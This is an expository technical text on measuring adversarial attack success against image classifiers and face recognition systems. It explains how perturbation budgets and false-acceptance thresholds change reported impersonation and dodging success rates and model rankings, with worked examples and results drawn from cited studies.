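Testing at a single budget can also give a misleading ranking, because the model that comes out ahead can depend on the budget chosen. Dong and colleagues compared two defences on CIFAR-10, PGD-AT and TRADES, both of which train the model on attacked images. PGD-AT had the higher clean accuracy, 87.3% against 84.9%. Under one iterative attack with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, TRADES had 56.8% accuracy and PGD-AT had 48.3%. Against white-box attacks, TRADES was still ahead at 0.05, but PGD-AT was ahead at 0.15.

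Model rankings often change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked RobustBench's models using a different budget from the one RobustBench uses. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, all ten models moved by at least two.

A budget may also be too large to distinguish between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compared many kinds of image classifier, found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all those without special training to below 10%. The study used a weaker set of attacks for its main results so that differences between the models would remain visible. A smaller budget would have been another way to do this while keeping the strong attack.

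Leaderboards use one budget so that everyone can compare results directly and developers know what to train for. As a compromise, some papers report results at a few budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* uses 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Scionis and colleagues propose a single score for the whole range, based on the gap between a model's curve and the best accuracy that any model in the comparison achieves at each budget. This avoids choosing one budget, but a model's score can change when somebody adds a better model to the comparison.

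Even a full curve shows only whether an attack succeeds on each input. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes this limitation and adds adversarial sparsity, a measure of how rare the harmful alterations are within the budget. Two models can have the same accuracy under attack even if an attacker has to search much harder to fool one of them. This difference matters if the attacker has limited time, but a worst-case measure excludes it by design.

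A more basic objection is that real attackers do not have to keep to a mathematical limit on pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues accept that such limits are unrealistic, but they defend the tests by arguing that a classifier that fails under a small, well-defined change will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. But a good result within the limit does not show that the system would withstand makeup or a mask.

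### Errors with unequal costs

One minus accuracy under attack gives every mistake the same weight. Zhang and Sun mention two consequences of weak face recognition: a stranger may get into somebody's bank account, or an owner may be unable to unlock a phone because of the lighting. The second is much less serious, since the owner can usually try again or type a passcode.

Suppose two systems are each tested on 500 altered impostor pairs and 500 altered genuine pairs. The first wrongly accepts 20 impostor pairs and wrongly rejects 180 genuine pairs, while the second wrongly accepts 180 and wrongly rejects 20. Both have an error under attack of 20%. If a false acceptance costs a bank £5,000 and a false rejection costs £1 of a customer's time, the first system's mistakes cost £100,180 and the second's cost £900,020.

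In other uses, a missed match can do more harm than a false one. When police search for a dangerous suspect, a missed match may let the suspect go free, while an officer can check a false match before acting on it. So no fixed set of weights would suit every user of the same face recognition model.

The usual reply is that benchmark designers cannot know how much harm each kind of error will do, so they should report the error rates and let users weigh them. This works well for face verification, which has only two kinds of error. It is harder for an ImageNet classifier, which can confuse any of 1,000 classes with any of the other 999. Testers would have to decide in advance which confusions are serious and count those separately.

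### A fixed decision rule

An ordinary image classifier picks the class with the highest score, so it has no decision threshold to adjust. Two laboratories that test the same model on the same altered images will therefore get the same error under attack.

Some defences add randomness, so the same image can receive different answers. Croce and Hein tested these defences five times and reported the average. For one defence with a reported accuracy under attack of 52.8%, they measured 26.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points between runs. Repeating the test deals with this variation because the randomness follows a known procedure that the user does not adjust.

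Some classifiers refuse to answer when an input looks more suspicious than a chosen threshold allows. A stricter threshold also rejects more harmless inputs, so Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the results across the possible thresholds.

A face verification system always needs an operating threshold. Until someone sets one, the system makes no decisions that can be scored as right or wrong, so its accuracy under attack is undefined.

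If a tester fixes the decision rule by choosing the threshold before the attack, and reports that threshold with the result, one minus accuracy under attack is a valid measure of that system at that threshold. But an operator who uses the same network with a different threshold cannot calculate the new success rate from the published one without the similarity scores of the attacked pairs.

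## How the threshold determines the attack success rate

A tester who keeps the similarity scores of the attacked pairs can work out the attack success rate at any threshold by counting. If 700 of 1,000 impersonation attempts score 0.36 or more, the success rate at a threshold of 0.36 is 70%. Kim and colleagues present a histogram of the attack scores and a curve showing the success rate at every threshold.

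For a given false acceptance rate (FAR), the scores of unattacked impostor pairs determine the threshold, and the scores of the attacked pairs then determine the success rate at that threshold.

### From the false acceptance rate to the threshold

Let F₀(t) be the share of unattacked impostor pairs that score below t. With its threshold at t, the system accepts every pair that scores t or more, so:

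FAR = 1 − F₀(t)

To get a chosen rate a, the tester sets 1 − F₀(τ) equal to a and solves for the threshold:

τₐ = F₀⁻¹(1 − a)

For a target false acceptance rate (FAR) of *a*, the tester sets the threshold at the (1 − *a*) quantile of the impostor scores, so that a fraction *a* of the scores reach it. With 10,000 impostor pairs and a target FAR of 0.001, the tester sorts the scores from highest to lowest and uses the tenth as the threshold. Ten pairs then reach the threshold, or more if the eleventh score ties with the tenth.

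Parlayıcı and colleagues compared each of 500 photographs with every other, giving 124,750 pairs. Their threshold for a FAR of 0.01 is the score that about 1,250 of those pairs reach. According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, NIST also takes its thresholds from the quantiles of impostor scores. NIST (2017) plots the false match rate against the threshold so that anyone deploying an algorithm can look up the threshold for the rate they need.

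Some evaluators use a grid of thresholds instead. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) calculates error rates at 201 thresholds between 0 and 1, spaced 0.005 apart. The closest threshold on a grid may give a FAR slightly different from the target.

### From the threshold to the success rate

Let G(t) be the share of impersonation attempts that score below t, and H(t) the share of dodging attempts that do. Impersonation succeeds at or above the threshold and dodging succeeds below it, so at a FAR of a:

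impersonation ASR = 1 − G(τₐ) = 1 − G(F₀⁻¹(1 − a))

dodging ASR = H(τₐ) = H(F₀⁻¹(1 − a))

A stricter FAR means a higher threshold. If the attacked images stay the same, tightening the FAR therefore never raises impersonation success or lowers dodging success, whatever the attack or model. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods for disguising faces. Dodging success rose with each stricter FAR for ten of them and stayed at zero for the other two.

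Dodging ASR is the false rejection rate on attacked genuine pairs, and impersonation ASR is the false acceptance rate on attacked impostor pairs. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports dodging this way, giving the false non-match rate with and without the attack at false match rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. One commercial product does not allow a false match rate above 0.1%, so the paper tests it only at that setting.

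The same paper reports the share of people whose false non-match rate rose at all. By that count, an attack that makes the system reject one extra video frame of a person is as successful as one that makes it reject every frame.

The success rates for impersonation and dodging need not add up to 100%, because impersonation is measured on pairs of different people and dodging on pairs of the same person.

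### Attack success as an ROC curve

Plotting impersonation ASR against FAR gives an ROC curve with attacks in place of genuine pairs. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, define such a curve for any score that tends to be higher in one group than in another:

R(p) = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − p))

Here p is the share of the lower-scoring group above the threshold, and F₁ describes the scores of the higher-scoring group. This is the formula for impersonation ASR, where p is the FAR and F₁ is G.

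General results about ROC curves therefore apply to attacks. The curve stays the same if a strictly increasing function converts all the scores to another scale. For example, a supplier that converts cosine similarities into confidence scores from 0 to 100 in this way changes the thresholds but not the curve. The curve also does not depend on the proportion of users who are attackers.

An attack that didn't change the scores would succeed at a rate equal to the FAR, such as 0.1% at a FAR of 0.001. An attack whose images scored like new photographs of the target would succeed as often as genuine pairs are accepted at every threshold. Kim and colleagues produced faces that looked little like their targets, yet some scored higher than a second real photograph of the target.

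The slope of the curve shows how quickly impersonation success changes with the FAR. Let f₀ and g be the densities of the impostor and impersonation scores, which measure how many scores lie close to a given value. Raising the threshold by a small amount dτ lowers the FAR by f₀(τ)dτ and the success rate by g(τ)dτ. Dividing the second by the first gives:

slope = g(τₐ) / f₀(τₐ)

The corresponding slope for dodging is −h(τₐ) / f₀(τₐ), where h is the density of the dodging scores. Very few impostor pairs score near a strict threshold, so f₀ is tiny there and the slope can be very steep. Lowering the FAR from 0.001 to 0.0001, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, can therefore change the attack success rate by tens of points.

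*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that in medical testing, the best threshold is where the slope equals a ratio that reflects how common each group is and how serious each kind of error is. This rule does not work for the attack curve, because the operator wants to reject both attackers and ordinary impostors. A stricter threshold also rejects more genuine users, but they do not appear in the plot.

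In *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) plot the share of genuine pairs accepted against the share of attacks accepted. They conclude that raising the threshold is probably not a practical defence against their attack, because the system would also reject many more genuine users.

A stricter threshold can make a model reject many more genuine pairs. When Kim and colleagues lowered one model's false match rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the share of genuine pairs accepted on Labeled Faces in the Wild fell from 99.63% to 94.47%. On AgeDB, where photographs of the same person can be many years apart, it fell from 93.43% to 34.23%.

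### An example with normal scores

Suppose that a system's scores follow normal distributions with these invented values:

| Pairs | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked impostor pairs | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Impersonation attempts | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dodging attempts | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) gives the quantile formula for normal scores, which here becomes:

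τₐ = 0.05 + 0.10 × Φ⁻¹(1 − a)

For a FAR of 0.001, Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.090, so the threshold is 0.359. This is 0.51 standard deviations below the mean impersonation score, and 69.6% of impersonation attempts reach it. It is 0.09 standard deviations above the mean dodging score, and 53.6% of dodging attempts fall below it. The same calculation at four FARs gives:

| FAR | Threshold | Impersonation ASR | Dodging ASR | Average |
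|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.283 | 92.9% | 25.0% | 59.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.359 | 69.6% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.422 | 39.2% | 76.4% | 57.8% |
| 0.000001 | 0.525 | 5.9% | 96.0% | 50.9% |

The images and the model are the same in every row. A paper that reported only the first row would suggest that impersonators nearly always fool the system and dodgers usually do not, while one that reported only the last row would suggest the opposite.

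At a FAR of 0.001, the impersonation density is 4.37 and the impostor density is 0.0337, so the slope of the impersonation success rate against the FAR is about 130. Lowering the FAR by 0.0001 should therefore reduce the success rate by about 1.3 percentage points. The exact reduction is 1.4 points because the curve gets steeper as the FAR falls. At a FAR of 0.01, the slope is only 6.4. Near a threshold of 0.359, a threshold error of 0.005 changes the success rate by about 2.2 points.

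The threshold also affects how large an improvement in the attack appears. Suppose a better method adds 0.02 to every impersonation score. The success rate then rises by 2.8 points at a FAR of 0.01, 8.1 points at 0.001, 9.8 points at 0.0001 and 3.5 points at 0.000001. The gain looks small when nearly all attempts already succeed or nearly all fail, because few scores are close enough to the threshold to cross it.

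Parlayıcı and colleagues found the same effect in real data when they compared two methods of preparing photographs for a recognition model. Across perturbation budgets, the gap in dodging success between the two methods varied by a factor of 8.2, while the gap in similarity scores varied by a factor of only 1.34.

A larger change in scores can raise an attack's success rate from near zero to near 100%. Kim and colleagues tested an earlier attack that had no access to the target model. Its scores averaged 0.33, and about 0.2% of them reached the threshold for a false match rate of one in a million. An idealised version with full access to its target model averaged 0.64, and more than 97% of its scores reached that threshold.

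Real impostor scores do not follow a normal distribution closely enough for the formula to give accurate strict thresholds. For one model, Kim and colleagues estimated thresholds of 0.142, 0.198, 0.253 and 0.310 for false match rates of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. For a rate of 0.000001, the estimated threshold was 0.542. A normal distribution fitted to the first two values would put it at 0.321, so very high impostor scores are much more common than that distribution predicts.

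This difference would greatly change an attack's measured success rate. With the impersonation scores from the example, it would be 84% at a threshold of 0.321 and 4% at 0.542. Testers therefore need to measure the upper end of the impostor distribution directly. Even then, few pairs determine the strictest threshold. Kim and colleagues drew 4,096 people at a time, which gives about 8.4 million impostor pairs, and only about eight of these can reach a threshold set to accept one in a million. They averaged the result over 1,000 draws.

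### Pooled success rates

In the example, the average of the impersonation and dodging rates changes much less than either rate. Lowering the FAR from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces impersonation success by 87 percentage points and raises dodging success by 71, while the average stays between 51% and 62%. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

If a share w of the attempts are impersonations and the rest are dodging, the pooled rate is:

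pooled ASR = w × impersonation ASR + (1 − w) × dodging ASR

A small rise in the threshold lowers the pooled rate by w × g(τ) per unit through impersonation and raises it by (1 − w) × h(τ) per unit through dodging. With equal weights, these effects cancel where the impersonation and dodging densities are equal. In the example, this happens at a threshold of about 0.346, where the pooled rate peaks at 61.7%. Near that threshold, the pooled rate barely changes, although impersonation and dodging success both change quickly.

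With other weights, the pooled rate can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter. If three quarters of the attempts are impersonations, lowering the FAR from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces the pooled rate from 75.9% to 28.4%. If three quarters are dodging attempts, the same change raises it from 42.0% to 73.5%. The stricter system therefore looks much more secure with the first mix and much less secure with the second, although the attacks are equally effective in both.

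A tester can easily pool dodging and impersonation by accident. The ASR formula that Yang and colleagues use covers both genuine and impostor pairs, so it would allow pooling, although they report the two attacks separately. The standard verification test on Labeled Faces in the Wild has 3,000 pairs of each kind, so a tester who attacked every pair and reported one minus accuracy under attack would be giving an equal-weight average of the two success rates.

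A pooled figure would be useful to an operator who knew what mix of attacks to expect and considered both kinds of error equally harmful, but few operators are in that position.

### Attacks that stop at the threshold

The calculations above apply several thresholds to one set of attack scores. This is valid only if the attack would have produced the same images at each threshold.

Many attacks meet this condition. In Yang and colleagues' main formulation, an impersonation attack makes the altered photograph as similar to the target as the perturbation budget allows, while a dodging attack makes it as dissimilar as possible to another photograph of the same person. The tester applies the threshold only afterwards, to count successes. The attack by Kim and colleagues also does not use the threshold, which they assume the attacker does not know. It makes a fixed set of 100 queries and then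 builds one image from the returned scores.

Other attacks use the threshold while they search. For dodging, Yang and colleagues adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to minimise:

‖x′ − x‖² + c × max(δ − D(x′, xʳ), 0)

x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one and xʳ is another photograph of the same person. D is the squared distance between the feature vectors of x′ and xʳ, δ is the distance threshold, and c sets the relative weight of the two terms. The second term penalises the attack while x′ and xʳ still match, and becomes zero once their distance reaches δ. After that, only a smaller alteration can reduce the total, so the search tends to end with a photograph that only just avoids a match.

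Yang and colleagues also search for the smallest perturbation budget that lets an attack succeed. This search gives similar results, because the budget it finds is only just large enough.

Wang and colleagues found impersonation results of this kind when they attacked the face model CurricularFace. They measured dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted a pair at 0.4278 or below. The table gives the dissimilarity between each attack's images and the target photograph, and the success rates against that photograph and against other photographs of the same person.

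| Attack | Dissimilarity | Success, same photograph | Success, other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.4184 | 100% | 16.50% |
| DeepFool | 0.4259 | 100% | 11.32% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.4277 | 99.81% | 10.75% |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | 0.0794 | 100% | 94.88% |

All four attacks look almost equally strong when tested on the photograph they targeted. The first three only just passed the threshold, so small differences between that photograph and another of the same person usually made them fail. Wang and colleagues' own attack continued until the dissimilarity stopped falling appreciably, and it nearly always worked on other photographs of the person too.

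A stricter threshold would reveal the same lack of margin. The threshold of 0.4278 was set at the equal error rate of 4.41%, so it was far more lenient than one set at a FAR of 0.001. If a tester rescored the first three attacks at a FAR of 0.001, their success rates would probably fall sharply. That drop would be weak evidence of how well the attacks would do if the tester ran them against the stricter threshold from the start.

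The invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the impersonation attack stops as soon as it reaches a score of 0.283, the threshold for a FAR of 0.01, and its successful images all score between 0.283 and 0.300. If scores rise steadily during the search, stopping there leaves the success rate at that threshold unchanged at 92.9%. None of the saved images passes the stricter threshold of 0.359, but 69.6% of attempts would have reached it if the attack had continued. To find the success rate at the stricter threshold, the tester has to run the attack again with that threshold as its goal, or let it run until the score stops improving.

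Rescoring impersonation images at a more lenient threshold causes less trouble. An impersonation that reached 0.359 also succeeds at 0.283, although the attacker may have altered the image more than necessary. Dodging succeeds when the score falls below the threshold, so the directions are reversed. Successful dodging images still count at a stricter FAR, where the threshold is higher, but they may fail at a more lenient FAR, where it is lower, because their scores cluster just below the original threshold.

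The shape of the ROC curve can reveal that an impersonation attack stopped early. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave only if the ratio g/f₀ never falls as the score rises. An early-stopping attack breaks this condition because its scores pile up just above one threshold, with almost none higher up. Its success rate stays near zero at strict FARs, then jumps near the FAR the tester targeted.

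A tester who runs an attack that searches for the smallest successful alteration to each input can compute the success rate at every perturbation budget, but only for the threshold used in the attack. If the attack instead pushes the score as far as it can within a fixed budget, the tester can compute the success rate at every threshold for that budget. To vary both, the tester has to repeat the first attack at several thresholds or the second at several budgets.

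Rescoring old images at the new threshold is the right test when the images cannot change. If someone posts holiday photographs altered to avoid a match and a search engine later changes its threshold, it will still compare the photographs already online, so the rescored rate measures how much protection they still give. But an impersonator at a login screen can make a new image after the operator raises the threshold, so the tester has to make new images too.

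## Attack success measured at lenient and strict thresholds

Attack studies use very different thresholds. Some thresholds accept about one impostor pair in twenty when there is no attack, and others accept one in a million. An impersonation attack that nearly always succeeds at a lenient threshold may almost never succeed at a strict one.

### How studies choose a threshold

Researchers use six main conventions:

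- The most accurate threshold on a benchmark. Yang and colleagues use the threshold at which each model gets the most pairs right on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).
- The equal error rate. Massoli and colleagues use this threshold, as do Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022), in *ReFace*, who measured it on unaltered photographs.
- A FAR of 0.01 or 0.001. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* uses both and describes them as the usual choice in face recognition research.
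- A FAR of 0.0001 or 0.00001. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) reports results at both. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, gives 0.0001 as the highest rate that NIST and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, allow.
- A FAR of 0.000001. NIST reports its verification tests at this rate, and Kim and colleagues use it for open-source models.
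- A score that the supplier sets or recommends. The makeup paper lists 69.10 for Face++, 80.00 for Baidu and 69.00 for Aliyun.

The equal error rate usually gives a lenient threshold. One model that Hussain and colleagues tested was 95.2% accurate at this threshold, so it accepts roughly 5% of impostor pairs. Massoli and colleagues' attack on feature vectors succeeded in 92.8% of impersonation attempts at such a threshold, but in only 18.9% of dodging attempts. Before the attack, 5.4% of the genuine pairs had already failed to match.

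A small benchmark can also lead researchers to use lenient thresholds. LFW has 3,000 impostor pairs, so fewer than one would pass on average at a FAR of 0.0001. *Position* therefore gives its main results at a FAR of 0.01.

Even a supplier's default threshold can be unclear. Hussain and colleagues tested Amazon's service at a threshold of 0.5, which they call the default, but Kim and colleagues give the default as 80 out of 100. In Hussain and colleagues' test of dodging, the attack reduced the share of genuine pairs that Amazon matched from 91.0% to 30.2%. At a threshold of 80, Amazon would have matched no more of the altered pairs, so the attack would have looked at least as strong.

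### RobFR and the most accurate threshold

In their RobFR benchmark, Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary face models, nine defended models and two commercial services. They attacked the 15 ordinary models with full access, then used each as a substitute model to create attacks on the others. They also searched for the smallest alteration that succeeded on each pair of face images and reported the median size for each model.

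The benchmark's distance thresholds range from 1.083 for the AM-IR model to 1.683 for MobileNet, which correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.46 and 0.16. Models normally have different cosine thresholds, but at these thresholds their FARs also differ.

With equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, the most accurate threshold minimises the sum of the FAR and the FRR, however the errors are split between them. A model with 99.7% accuracy gets about 18 of the 6,000 LFW pairs wrong, so its FAR is 0.6% if all 18 are false acceptances and zero if none are. SphereFace, with 98.2% accuracy, makes about 108 errors, so its FAR could be as high as 3.6%. A model may therefore have a high impersonation rate partly because it accepts more strangers even without an attack.

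Yang and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture affects its robustness more than its loss function (the quantity that training minimises) does. They also found that larger networks usually resist attacks better. The table shows the range of median alterations, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

| Models compared | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight networks trained with the same loss | 0.59 to 0.85 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
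| One architecture trained with five losses | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.71 |

Architecture makes the larger difference for dodging, as they concluded, but the loss function matters more for impersonation. The five models in the second row have cosine thresholds between 0.22 and 0.46, so differences in FAR may account for some of their spread.

Yang and colleagues also concluded that impersonation is harder than dodging. Their attack on Microsoft's service succeeded less often at impersonation (65.0%) than at dodging (76.7%). In the white-box Carlini–Wagner tests, however, impersonation needed a smaller median alteration than dodging on 14 of the 15 models. The threshold also partly determines which attack is harder.

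The strongest defence was adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. The most resistant of these models raised the median alteration for dodging to 2.38, but it correctly classified only 91.0% of unaltered pairs even at its most accurate threshold, which is about 540 errors in 6,000 pairs.

Yang and colleagues tested Microsoft's service at a threshold of 0.326, the most accurate on LFW. Hussain and colleagues tested it at 0.5, where it failed to match 17.0% of genuine pairs before their attack and 97.9% after. The higher threshold may explain only part of the difference between 97.9% and Yang and colleagues' 76.7%, because the two studies used different attacks.

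### Amazon's service at 80, 90 and 99

Kim and colleagues measured impersonation on Amazon's face comparison service at thresholds of 80 (the default), 90, and 99 (the recommended value). They enrolled one photograph from each LFW genuine pair, used 100 queries about each enrolled face to generate a new face, and counted how often the service accepted the generated face as the target.

They reproduced an earlier attack and then added their improvements in stages. The table gives the success rate of each version on LFW.

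| Attack | 80 | 90 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, reproduced | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| With improvement A | 70.89% | 48.98% | 2.83% |
| With improvement B | 99.60% | 97.37% | 46.68% |
| With A and B | 99.67% | 98.20% | 56.10% |
| With A, B and a new image generator | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

At a threshold of 80, the last three versions differ by 0.3 percentage points, and the new image generator seems to add almost nothing. At 99, the generator raises the success rate by 36.7 points. The attacks looked alike at the lenient threshold because nearly all their images passed it. Raising the threshold showed how much further above the default some images scored.

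The number of queries also mattered more at the strict threshold. At thresholds of 80 and 90, about 60 queries were enough to bring the success rate close to 100%. At 99, the rate stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose sharply.

The success rate at 99 remained high across datasets and training runs. The full attack succeeded in 95.24% of cases on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal and profile views, and in 96.87% on AgeDB, where the photographs can be many years apart. When Kim and colleagues trained the image generator with five different random seeds, the success rate at 99 averaged 91.88%.

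The original paper on the earlier attack reported success rates of 27.0% at a threshold of 80 and 13.9% at 90, higher than the reproduced 21.13% and 9.27%. Kim and colleagues suspect that Amazon had changed its face model in the meantime. If so, a supplier's update can make the same score harder to reach, and a published rate needs to be reported with the model version or test date as well as the threshold.

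These rates are for images sent directly to the service. An attacker at a real checkpoint would also have to present the face to a camera and pass any check for a live person.

### Rankings that change with the threshold

A team with some of the same members had tested Amazon's service at two thresholds a year earlier. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated faces meant to be accepted as the target while having a chosen appearance, such as a different sex. They compared five versions of the attack on celebrity portraits, with each version producing faces of one sex or ethnic group. Success rates ranged from 92.0% to 99.2% at a threshold of 80, and from 8.6% to 41.0% at 99.

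The threshold also changed the ranking of the attacks. The version that produced Asian faces succeeded slightly more often than the one that produced White faces at a threshold of 80 (98.8% against 98.2%), but much less often at 99 (24.6% against 41.0%).

The same study compared attacks that relied on transfer from other models, without querying Amazon. At the default threshold of 80, the version that produced female faces had a higher success rate than an older method (33.20% versus 29.86%). Its success rate was lower at a threshold of 99 (1.60% versus 3.41%), so reporting only the default threshold would have hidden the change in ranking.

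*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) also tested its attack at several false match rates and found that the attack's relative advantage over the baseline grew as the rate became stricter. A relative advantage can grow even while the gap in percentage points shrinks. In the 2025 Amazon tests without queries, the version that produced White faces had a success rate of 62.8% at a threshold of 80, compared with 23.8% for the version that produced male faces. At a threshold of 99, the rates were 6.6% and 1.2%. The ratio between them rose from 2.6 to 5.5, while the gap fell from 39 percentage points to 5.4.

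Success rates can fall steeply even between two strict thresholds. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, the highest success rate against ArcFace fell from 23.8% at a FAR of 0.0001 to 6.7% at 0.00001, and the highest against FaceNet fell from 0.92% to 0.09%. In two other tests against ArcFace, success rates of 1.64% and 0.45% at the higher FAR fell to 0.07% and 0.08% at the lower, where too few images passed to distinguish between the two attacks. Weak attacks can therefore be hard to compare at a very strict threshold, as strong ones can be at a lenient threshold.

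### Open-source models at a false acceptance rate of one in a million

Kim and colleagues also tested four open-source models at three false acceptance rates, with full access only to ArcFace. The table gives the LFW results for three of the models.

| Model and attack | FAR 0.0001 | FAR 0.00001 | FAR 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, earlier attack | 99.80% | 96.77% | 16.77% |
| ArcFace, stronger attack | 100% | 100% | 76.83% |
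| ViT-KPRPE, earlier attack | 88.93% | 63.97% | 0.57% |
| ViT-KPRPE, stronger attack | 99.96% | 99.63% | 32.63% |
| TopoFR, earlier attack | 98.83% | 91.57% | 24.13% |
| TopoFR, stronger attack | 100% | 100% | 89.27% |

At a FAR of 0.0001, which would already count as strict in many papers, both attacks nearly always succeed against ArcFace and TopoFR. Even at 0.00001, the stronger attack has a success rate above 99% on all three models. The rate falls well below 99% only at 0.000001, where it also varies greatly between models.

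Attack success drops sharply at the last step because the thresholds jump. For ViT-KPRPE, the cosine threshold rises from 0.301 to 0.520, and many generated faces score between these values.

The strictest threshold can reject real users more often than attackers. At a FAR of 0.000001 on AgeDB, ArcFace accepted 34.23% of genuine pairs and 87.03% of the generated faces. For TopoFR, the figures were 58.57% and 93.47%. This can happen because the attacker targets the specific photograph on file, while a real user may look quite different from a photograph taken years earlier.

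### Near-zero success rates

The earlier attack's success rate on Amazon's service was only 0.33% at the recommended threshold because the attack was weak, not because the threshold stopped impersonation. The stronger attack succeeded more often with the same 100 queries per target.

A small query budget can have the same effect. Kim and colleagues limited two other attacks on ArcFace to 100 queries, though these attacks normally use thousands. One succeeded in 0.49% of attempts even at the most accurate threshold, and the other in 1.22% at a FAR of 0.0001. The paper that introduced the second attack had reported 96.25% with 4,000 queries at a FAR of 0.001. The more lenient FAR accounts for some of that difference, but an attack limited to a fortieth of its usual queries is a poor test of a model.

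Testing an attack on more targets gives a tighter limit on that attack's success rate, but not on the success rate of other attacks. If an attack fails on all of 3,000 independent targets, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 0.1%.

A near-zero rate is more informative when the same attack works well on comparable models. In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues trained a prototype model to work with a higher threshold. At a FAR of 0.000001, the 2026 team's stronger attack succeeded in 0.13% of attempts on this model and 89.27% on TopoFR. This is good evidence that the new training hinders the attack. But the attacker used the same substitute model throughout, and the attack might succeed more often with a substitute that more closely resembled the prototype.

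### Dodging at several false acceptance rates

Dodging is harder at lenient thresholds, so Parlayıcı and colleagues used FARs of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, noting that strong attacks reach a ceiling at stricter rates. A standard attack succeeded in 43.5%, 52.3% and 74.7% of cases at these rates, and a stronger one in 89.7%, 94.3% and 98.0%. The gap between them narrowed from 46 percentage points at the most lenient rate to 23 at the strictest.

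These results come from comparing each altered photograph with its unaltered version, as most studies do. When the researchers instead used the person's other photographs and averaged the comparison, the standard attack succeeded in 52.6%, 58.5% and 67.1% of cases. Its success rate was higher than in the same-photograph comparison at a FAR of 0.10 but lower at 0.01. The choice of comparison photograph therefore affects how strongly the success rate depends on the threshold.

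*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* tested seven recognition systems on phone videos of photographs of 50 people, displayed on a laptop screen. Each photograph was filmed for eight seconds, once normally and once with electromagnetic interference near the camera. Each system compared frames from the same clip. The table gives the false rejection rates for two of the systems.

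| System and condition | FAR 0.001 | FAR 0.01 | FAR 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, normal | 0.66% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| DINOv3, interference | 100% | 98.3% | 73.2% |
| VGG-Face, normal | 5.2% | 7.2% | 3.9% |
| VGG-Face, interference | 7.58% | 7.3% | 6.4% |

The interference had a large effect on DINOv3, but the effect shrank as the threshold became more lenient. Two other systems, both from the InsightFace project, made no false rejections at any of the three FARs, with or without interference. For VeriLook, a commercial product, interference raised the false rejection rate from zero to 22.0% at an FAR of 0.001, the only one tested for that system.

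The VGG-Face results are too noisy to show much. The model's normal false rejection rate rises from 5.2% to 7.2% when the false acceptance rate goes from 0.001 to 0.01, which could not happen if the comparisons were the same. The study used random samples of frames, and the rates under interference varied by almost 20 points, while the interference itself seems to have added at most a few. The study also compared frames within a clip, whereas a login system usually compares a new image with an older photograph on file.

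The study also measured how often a system accepted a person filmed under interference as somebody else. For VGG-Face, this happened to 14% of people at a FAR of 0.001, 30% at 0.01 and 96% at 0.05. The rate rises with the FAR, as impersonation success does, but much of it may not be due to the interference. If a match with any of the other 49 people counts, and the comparisons are independent, a person filmed without interference would have about a 5%, 39% and 92% chance of at least one false match at the three FARs.

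## Whether a stated false acceptance rate is the real one

An attack success rate at a FAR of 0.001 is meaningful only if the threshold accepts one impostor pair in a thousand, and often it does not. A threshold calibrated on measured impostor scores gives the intended FAR only for the model, the image preparation and the kind of people in the test. Researchers have nevertheless copied thresholds from one paper to the next, and some have set strict thresholds from samples in which the value depends on one or two pairs.

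### What a threshold depends on

The appropriate threshold depends on how the photographs were prepared as well as on the model. When a system aligns and crops a face, the network receives little except the face. If a tester instead shrinks the whole photograph to the network's input size, the network also receives the background, and portraits of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that using whole photographs raises impostor scores. For MobileFace, the average rose from 0.018 on aligned crops to 0.090.

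The threshold that gives a particular FAR also depends on the people in the photographs. For one open-source model, Kim and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.265 to get a FAR of 0.001 on CASIA-WebFace, a collection with about 10,600 people. On three standard benchmarks, the thresholds for the same model and FAR were 0.250, 0.216 and 0.207. Some of this spread is chance, because the benchmarks have only 3,000 or 3,500 impostor pairs each. Kim and colleagues used the CASIA-WebFace thresholds, which were usually similar to or higher than the benchmark thresholds, and argue that their impersonation rates are therefore unlikely to be too high.

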